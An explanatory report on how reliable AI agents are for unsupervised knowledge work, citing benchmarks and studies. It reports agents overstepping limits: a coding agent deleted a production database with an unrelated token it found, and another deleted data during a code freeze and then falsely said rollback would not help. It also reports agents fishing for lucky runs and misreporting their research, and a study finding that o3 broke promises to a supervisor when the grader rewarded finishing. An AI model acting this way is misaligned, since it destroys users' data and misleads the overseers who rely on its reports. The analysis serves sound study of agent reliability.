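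Higher accuracy also improves some parts of reliability more than others. Outcome consistency rises almost automatically once an agent succeeds nearly every time, but discrimination does not, as the tracker's most accurate agent shows. Discrimination may even become more valuable as agents improve, because a reviewer has to read more correct work to find each remaining mistake.

Another objection is that people sometimes want variation. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, so Rabanser and colleagues let users drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their work. Contract review requires both variation and consistency. A lawyer may welcome three different wordings for a replacement clause, but the agent should give the same answer every time about whether the original clause breaches the playbook.

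It is less clear whether an agent should always follow the same steps to its verdict. An agent that tries different steps may find a way round an obstacle, but its work is harder to audit. Similarity of steps between runs makes up a third of the Princeton consistency score. A department that checks only the finished memo could reasonably leave out that part of the score.

### How much shorter tasks must be for 80% success

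Companies can also ask how long a task can be before an agent fails too often. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, estimates this for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed in half its attempts. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a curve relating success to human time. The same curve gives the 80% horizon.

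A model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete 80% of the time, is much shorter than its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. Between these two models, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold and the 80% horizon about two and a half times.

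The exact horizons are uncertain. After METR corrected an error in its method in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly affect how fast the horizons double. METR finds similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons, so the contrast between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that reliability is falling further behind.

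METR's published horizons also lag behind the newest models. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took figures from METR's data file in October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few suitable tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

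An agent fails one time in five on tasks at its 80% horizon, which is too often for most unsupervised work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To estimate one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Giving an agent shorter tasks may not help as much as the two horizons suggest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. A manager who splits half-hour assignments into five-minute pieces may therefore gain little reliability on each piece, and the agent then has to get every piece right.

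A time horizon also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency on these tasks would be between roughly 0.67 and 0.81. GPT-5 resembled Agent A on most of the tasks and Agent B on the others. A manager could learn not to give it the third it always fails, but she would still have to check its work on the third with mixed results and on any task she couldn't confidently place in a group.

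METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which makes them easier than much office work. Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

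Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from Epoch's index, so it is not a METR measurement. When he matches the models more closely, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, in which case the agents' failures would be weak evidence of how reliable they are. Even so, a company that planned its supervision around benchmark horizons could leave agents unsupervised for far too long.

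## Judgement in tasks without a written standard

METR and Princeton could score their agents because someone had defined success in advance. Most knowledge work has no such standard. A legal department's playbook comes close for single clauses, since it gives the company's position on matters such as liability caps. But it does not specify which of thirty departures from those positions the general counsel should hear about, or when the memo is finished. Lawyers say these decisions require judgement, but that term is too vague to test until someone breaks it into smaller decisions.

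### Five decisions in one contract file

Suppose a marketing manager sends the agent a supplier's contract file and asks for a list of unusual terms. An earlier email in the file mentions that she needs the software for a product launch in March. An agent that infers what she wants will begin its memo with the clause that lets the supplier postpone delivery, even if the playbook allows that clause. The department can test for this by giving the agent the same contract twice, with a different email each time, and checking whether the memo changes.

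The agent also has to judge which issues matter. If only two of the thirty departures could change the decision to sign, a memo that lists all thirty in page order is accurate but leaves the reader the hard task of identifying those two. To test the agent's judgement, two lawyers could each list the issues they consider most important before seeing the memo, then check where the agent ranked them.

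Sometimes the evidence conflicts. The order form gives a term of one year, the main agreement gives three, and a salesman has promised by email that the customer can leave at any time. A careful reviewer looks for the clause that determines which document prevails. If a tester rewrites that clause in favour of the order form, the agent's answer should change from three years to one, but it should stay the same if she only makes the salesman's email longer and friendlier.

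How good the work needs to be depends on the stakes. An agent might reasonably skim the annexes for a $2,000 subscription, but it should read every page for a $2 million system. A tester could test this judgement by hiding a serious problem in the last annex and varying only the price.

Finally, the agent has to know when to ask. It should interrupt the manager about a missing price, but not about a misspelt street name. Researchers test this by deleting details from instructions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details from half of its tasks, such as the colour of an item that the agent has to buy. The other half are complete, so the test also identifies agents that ask unnecessarily.

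*CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask for clarification. It reports that its agent asked on 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly chose whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. The agent must therefore have been right on less than 83.95% of the clear instructions, and asked needlessly on more than 16% of them. That rate might be tolerable if an agent faced one such choice per contract, but it faces many in a single file.

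*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a test with 285 vague task variants in which models followed widely different strategies for asking for clarification. A department that switches models may therefore have to relearn what its agent will ask about and what it will guess. The manager's launch date is a harder case than a deleted colour because nothing in the contract would show the agent that a date was missing.

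### Two research papers that experts rejected

A research project requires all of these decisions over several days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. The human researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

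One question was whether researchers can separate a chatbot's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other required a detector that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, credit for renting processors, and full web access. It could start helper agents, including one that reviewed the finished paper, and could send drafts to three outside AI review tools. The researchers fixed a software bug, granted a one-day extension (included in the six days) and asked for a more readable final draft, but left the research to the agents.

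The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own. Nevertheless, on a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 ("reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("strong reject").

Both agents went wrong early, when they chose what to pursue. The one studying personality planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. The first gave some encouraging results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The one building a detector considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion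 "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. An agent reviewing a contract would make the same mistake if it looked for three kinds of problem, found none, and reported that the contract had no problems.

Feedback did not fix the problems in either project. The helper agent that reviewed the drafts did not accept any of them in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the agents had picked their examples by hand. But it listed these objections alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, as they needed to. When the outside review tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

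Neither agent could tell how much more work its paper needed. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, though that rule was written down. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to agents losing track of instructions during long projects.

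The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case their setup had caused the failures. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found real data to test on, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it still made no original contribution.

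Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team also gave the agents no way to decline to write a paper, which may have encouraged the negative paper. Still, the AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend, and most rejected the drafts too, though less harshly. The result is more likely to be out of date than unfair, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since the study.

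### An invention that two agents could not match

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a research task that Epoch AI set with a measurable goal but no prescribed method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their gains over a strong existing technique with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

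Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and part of the gain came from tricks outside the scope of the task. When Epoch compared training runs of similar duration and excluded the gain from those tricks, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents' own reports gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If such a method's scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and reporting only that run will look like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only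 in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also made borrowed ideas look new. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but a manager who believed either report would have adopted a method with little or no benefit.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished. Their results are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper, which both showed signs of having memorised. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its report did not mention. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it is better at inventing things. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments. In addition, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so the agents had trouble implementing a good idea as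 well as finding one.

Fable 5 did much better where the goal was narrower and the checks were stricter. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested how well 18 models could train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. To claim a record, an agent had to average eight runs whose random starting points it couldn't change, so a single lucky run would have helped it little.

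The models mostly found the same ideas, none fundamentally new, but they differed in how they weighed evidence. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one noisy run, much as Opus 4.8 did in the detector project. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas when other parts of the recipe had changed. This suggests that agents can judge evidence well when they have a clear score to measure their progress. Fable 5's result on Epoch's task may understate its ability because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited its capabilities in frontier AI research.

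### Learning to satisfy the grader

One possible cause of the weakness is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, an answer key or another model. Models therefore get the most practice on work that is easy to grade. They may also learn to produce whatever scores well, which can differ from what the user wants. For instance, a grader that gave one point for every departure from the playbook would reward a contract agent for listing all thirty, but not for singling out the two that matter.

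A model that aims for the grader's approval is hard to identify, because it behaves like a helpful one whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy tended to write in the style it associated with the grader, the grader's supposed preference was driving the choice.

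Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of those other parties conflicted with each other, the model's behaviour changed much less over the run. The method also worked reasonably well on models the researchers had trained to please a known party, though it often failed to detect a preference for users.

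They then tested honesty in two copies of the model. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

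| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A company that gave such a model an obvious test of honesty might be reassured, then get different behaviour on a task that seemed to reward only finishing.

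This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it shows little directly about office work. Most of the tasks were short coding problems, and the models came from a single run that left out the safety training a released product would normally get. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure. Above all, the experiment tests whose wishes a model follows when they conflict, and an agent could follow a lawyer's wishes faithfully but still fail to see which clause matters.

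Epoch's study fits the explanation fairly well, since both agents inflated the score Epoch would use to judge them. The two rejected papers fit it less well, because Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming in those projects, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. Lack of practice seems a more likely cause there, because it is hard to build a grader that rewards a good choice of research question.

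Developers may be able to build better graders. *ProfBench* (2025) argues that ease of checking should not limit what developers train models to do, and provides scoring criteria that call for professional knowledge. AI reviewers might also help, since they caught many of the faults in the two research papers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Models would also learn to satisfy any new grader, so training will improve their judgement only as far as the grader can recognise good judgement.

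### Signs of better judgement

Mollick gives examples of good judgement by Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than any model in these experiments. He asked it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It compared 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and asked Mollick before sending records requests to any of them. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had produced it. But he stopped the project before launch, so nobody knows whether it would have made money.

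Fable 5.2 did less well when Mollick asked for a fun and engaging version of a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. It also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. Each problem took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out, but the agent had noticed none of them. It had misjudged what he wanted and when the work was good enough, although he admits that some of this may have been a difference in taste or his own failure to explain.

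Benchmarks of professional work depend less on one person's impressions. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI explains that an expert compares the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and records a win, tie or loss. This comparison can reward judgement that a checklist would miss, because the expert can prefer a memo about two issues to one about thirty. But the client's needs are already written out, as they are in the *Remote Labor Index*.

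GDPval results can also be confused with those of GDPval-AA, a variant described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In GDPval-AA, a panel of judges compares pairs of outputs on 220 tasks. The ratings are relative to one reference AI model, so a high rating shows that a model beats other models, not necessarily that it matches a professional.

GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that the best model scored 12% at launch on 1 November. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. Progress was fast, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from judgement, because the fields also demand a lot of technical skill. The scores may understate what the models can do. Safety filters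 blocked some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and the law and finance tasks normally give no partial credit, so a nearly perfect memo can score the same as a useless one.

Agents' judgement is probably improving, but neither of these two models met Epoch's standard for an employee in Hong's test, so employers can't yet assume that judgement is good enough for work they don't check.

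### How often experts disagree

Calling an agent's judgement wrong assumes that competent people would agree on what is right, and often they don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

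These figures imply that each committee accepted about 25 of every 100 papers, and that the committees had only 12 or 13 of those in common. Committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 38 of every 100, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much.

The two committees' rejections were more dependable than their acceptances. If one committee rejected a paper, the other had only about a one in six chance of accepting it, and presumably a lower chance for a paper as weak as the two the agents wrote. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers is therefore unlikely to explain why both of the agents' papers were rejected. It would cast more doubt on a single acceptance announced by a developer, particularly since, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, developers can submit many AI-written papers and keep quiet about the failures.

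Disagreement also limits the score an agent can get. Suppose two lawyers agree 80% of the time on whether a memo is acceptable. An agent that copied all of the first lawyer's verdicts would score only 80% when the second lawyer graded it, and the missing 20% would not show whether its judgement was worse than the second lawyer's.

A legal department can allow for this by first measuring how often its own lawyers agree. It could ask two of them to separately choose the three issues in each contract that the general counsel should hear about. If they typically agree on two of the three, and the agent agrees with each of them about as often, its choices are within the normal range for that department. The most useful contracts for finding poor judgement are those where both lawyers chose the same issues and the agent chose others.

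## How agents' mistakes spread and whether they are corrected

A poor judgement early in a job usually does more harm than a late one, because later steps build on it. Suppose a contract's order form gives a term of one year while the main agreement gives three, at $90,000 a year. The agent overlooks the clause that makes the main agreement prevail, so it records a term of one year and a total cost of $90,000 instead of $270,000. Department heads can approve anything under $100,000, so the agent names the marketing director as approver and leaves out the general counsel. It also skims the clause on early termination, which would matter little in a one-year contract. The figures in the finished memo agree with one another because they all come from the same misreading, so a lawyer who checks the arithmetic will not find the mistake.

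Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, describe a similar failure in an agent that was using ordinary desktop programs to audit someone's subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment records and made up the charges. The invented figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post for a networking site. Editing the post would have left the memo wrong and the real charges missing.

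Hu and colleagues traced each of 619 failed runs back to its decisive error. The errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step. More than four-fifths were mistakes in reading the screen, planning or deciding when to stop. Unlike a misplaced click, these mistakes produce no error message.

### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the job. Then:

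chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

At 99% per step, the agent completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length of job at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step lets it complete a job ten times as long with the same odds.

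Recovery has the same effect as higher accuracy. If the agent or its supervisor catches and repairs a share r of the errors before they do harm, then:

chance of success with recovery = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors, one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. Its success rate over 100 steps is then about 90%, compared with 37% if it repaired none. If it repairs only half its errors, the rate is 61%.

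Steps in real jobs vary in difficulty. A job with 95 trivial steps and five that the agent gets right 82% of the time also has a 37% chance of success, but a reviewer who checked just those five could remove nearly all the risk. Errors are also linked, as when one misread term produced the wrong cost and the wrong approver. Linked errors tend to fall in the same jobs, so more jobs are error-free than the formula predicts from the average error rate. Many slips are also harmless, such as a misspelt street name in a memo or a fruitless search that takes the agent a minute.

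### Whether one mistake causes another

The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant during the job. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost always right on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns.

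The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a series of errors makes another error more likely.

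Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Leading agents now reason before they act, so they may largely avoid it. But the researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their experiment therefore measures new errors, not inherited ones. The contract agent's memo was wrong because of an inherited error, even though its later sums were all correct.

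### Documents damaged by repeated editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how damage builds up in a file. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to music notation. In one task, the model splits a ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers can measure the damage without an answer key. Each document goes through ten such round trips, or 20 edits, with no correction in between.

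The table shows how much of the original the three best of 19 models preserved.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These three lost 25% on average, and all 19 models together lost about half. The score gives more weight to changes that matter, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers a recipe's score a lot, while listing the ingredients in a different order doesn't lower it.

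Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the damage, and about half of Opus 4.6's runs had no such drop. Someone who checked only the first few edits could easily see perfect work and stop checking too soon. Early averages were also misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64%.

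GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% of the content after ten round trips. The constant-rate formula, applied to its loss on the first round trip, would have given only 56%. One likely reason for the gap is that some documents are easy to edit and stay intact, while the difficult ones suffer most of their damage early.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly altered it. Altered content is probably harder to notice, since a ledger with a wrong amount has the same number of entries as a correct one. Four OpenAI models did slightly worse when given tools to edit files and run code, though the software was basic. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, adds that commercial products can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools, and that the study did not measure whether users got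 their tasks done. Python code was a clear exception to the general result, with strong models losing less than 1% on average.

The newest model Laban and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, from March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra probably do less damage. But even with much higher scores, they could still leave a ledger unsafe to use after 20 unchecked edits.

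### How often agents repair their own errors

Agents repair far fewer than 90% of errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 89 command-line tasks. They identified the first complete solution in each run, recreated and graded it, then compared the grade with what the agent's own checks had found.

The agents checked their work almost every time. On average, their first round of checks detected 61% of the wrong solutions, and they repaired 49% of those. GPT-5.5 detected only 50% but repaired 75% of those, while Claude Opus 4.8 detected 58% and repaired 71%. Each of these two models therefore repaired about four in ten of its wrong solutions after detecting them in the first round.

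Later rounds of checking raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 49% at the first complete solution to 79% at the end, fixing nearly six in ten of its wrong solutions overall. But when GPT-5.5 found no problem in its first checks, its solution was correct only 64% of the time. A manager should therefore give little weight to an agent's report that it tested its work and found no errors.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) also found that poor or missing checks were the most common main cause of failure for each of four strong models, accounting for 47% to 60% of their failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly checked too weakly, while GPT-5.3-Codex mostly checked wrongly or not at all. Luo and colleagues found that agents hardly ever skipped checking, but their study also included successful runs and mostly used other models.

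Two studies of agents that operate websites and desktop programs seem to conflict on how often agents recover from mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using older models corrected 52% of 1,403 errors without help, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors, up from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which recovered in only 22% and 24% of attempts.

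The newer models did worse because they faced harder errors. Hu and colleagues restarted each agent partway through runs it had already failed, which excluded the errors it normally fixes. GPT-5.5 had completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start. Together, the studies suggest that agents repair many errors that show up immediately but few that stay hidden.

Agents also recovered less often the longer an error had gone unnoticed. The agents in Hu and colleagues' test could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When they took over 25 steps after the error, none of the six models recovered in 180 attempts. The published rates imply that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together made at most 12 of those attempts, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

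Telling an agent that it had made an error produced only about a third of the improvement that came from also telling it where the error was. A supervisor who writes "something is wrong with the total" may therefore get a new total based on the same misread term. Errors are also hard to locate automatically. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the best method on one benchmark identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

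Some models also correct other people's errors more readily than their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the model's own answer or in the user's message, and defined the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error ÷ success rate after the user's error)

Across 14 open models that did not reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot that size, a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct only about 28% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89%, so they were already able to correct many of these errors.

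Tsui had planted those errors. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. For natural errors, a lack of knowledge may matter more than whose error it is. A separate reviewing model still avoids the bias reported in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), where models rated their own earlier output more favourably than identical output credited to another model.

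### Mistakes that nobody can easily undo

An error can be corrected only if someone can still reverse it. A lawyer can correct a memo before anyone relies on it, and can restore a damaged ledger if she has kept a good copy. But she cannot undo the disclosure once a supplier has read a confidential file. If one error in ten is irreversible, an agent that is 99% accurate per step will still fail about 10% of its 100-step jobs, even if it repairs every other error.

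PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database this way on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Accounts on bubbles.town and in the AI Incident Database describe the steps. The right-hand column lists an ordinary safeguard missing at each step.

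| What happened | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|
| During a routine task in the test environment, the agent's login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. | A forced stop when the agent meets an unexpected obstacle |
| It looked for an access token (a password for software) and found one in an unrelated file. | Storage for tokens that the agent cannot read |
| PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of volumes. | A token limited to its purpose |
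| The agent's command reached the live system. | A barrier between the test and live systems |
| The hosting company, Railway, deleted the volume at a single request. | Confirmation by a person, or a delay before deletion |
| The volume also contained its own backups. | A recent backup stored elsewhere |

Written rules did not stop the agent. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Any one of the middle four safeguards would probably have prevented the deletion, and a recent separate backup would have made it much less serious. All six would also protect a company from a careless employee. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped recover the data, but PocketOS could not do this alone, and its customers' business suffered in the meantime.

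In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not restore the data, but he recovered it anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. Tom's Hardware reports that he expected this to prevent this kind of deletion. Replit also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes protected Replit's customers, but PocketOS used other suppliers, and nine months later its agent also crossed from a test system to a live one.

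### Learning from feedback

An agent doesn't automatically remember a mistake after a job ends, as an employee who had deleted a live database would. Its underlying model normally doesn't change while it works, so a correction lasts beyond the job only if someone stores it as a note, changes the agent's instructions or retrains the model.

Agents may learn from correcting an error within a single job. Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. The difference may be a sign of learning, but some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that has fixed one of these will probably fix the next even if it has learned nothing.

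Memory features are meant to carry corrections from one job to the next. Some products load a file of standing instructions at the start of each job, while others let the agent save notes and search them later. If a lawyer tells the contract agent that the company accepts a low liability cap from one trusted supplier, the agent can save that and apply it next time. But if it saves only "low caps are acceptable", it may accept them from every supplier.

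The evidence on whether stored experience helps agents is mixed. Duan and colleagues cite one study in which written reflections on failed attempts improved later attempts, and another in which stored experience passed on earlier errors. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, one model did better when it could see less of its own history, because it saw fewer of its mistakes. None of these results shows how well a commercial memory feature works after months of corrections in an office.

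Agents can also weaken a note when they pass it on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that firm requirements became caveats or optional checks in handoffs between agents, even when the issue stayed visible. For example, "Do not sign without the data annex" might become "the data annex may need review". An agent can also ignore an instruction it still has, as the research agents did with the conference's page limit.

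Bad feedback can also lead agents to undo correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that received complaints about work they had done correctly. In one case, a company's system logs were going to the only server that still accepted them, but a notice reported that some were getting lost. When asked to make delivery reliable, MiniMax-M2.7 sent the logs back to a server the supplier had already retired. A newer model, MiniMax-M3, kept the working server and reported that the problem was on the supplier's side. If a memory feature had saved the wrong fix, the agent might have repeated it on later jobs.

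Retraining can make agents better at correcting their own mistakes. Luo and colleagues let a stronger model take over from three smaller ones, check their solutions and repair any errors, then trained the smaller models on these examples. The smaller models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Hu and colleagues raised a small model's recovery rate by about ten points with similar training, although it still struggled when the error was 20 or more steps back. Training the same model on more error-free runs had not improved its recovery.

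These methods teach an agent a general habit of checking, but not specific facts, such as that a company accepts a particular supplier's liability cap. Retraining a model for every such correction would be slow and expensive. For most corrections, a legal department will do better to edit the playbook, where its lawyers can see what the agent will read and remove any entry that turns out to be wrong.

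## Which work can be checked, and what checking costs

Before a lawyer can correct the playbook, someone has to notice that the agent made a mistake. A computer can check some kinds of work in seconds, but others take an expert most of a day. Some mistakes go unnoticed until the contract has run for years.

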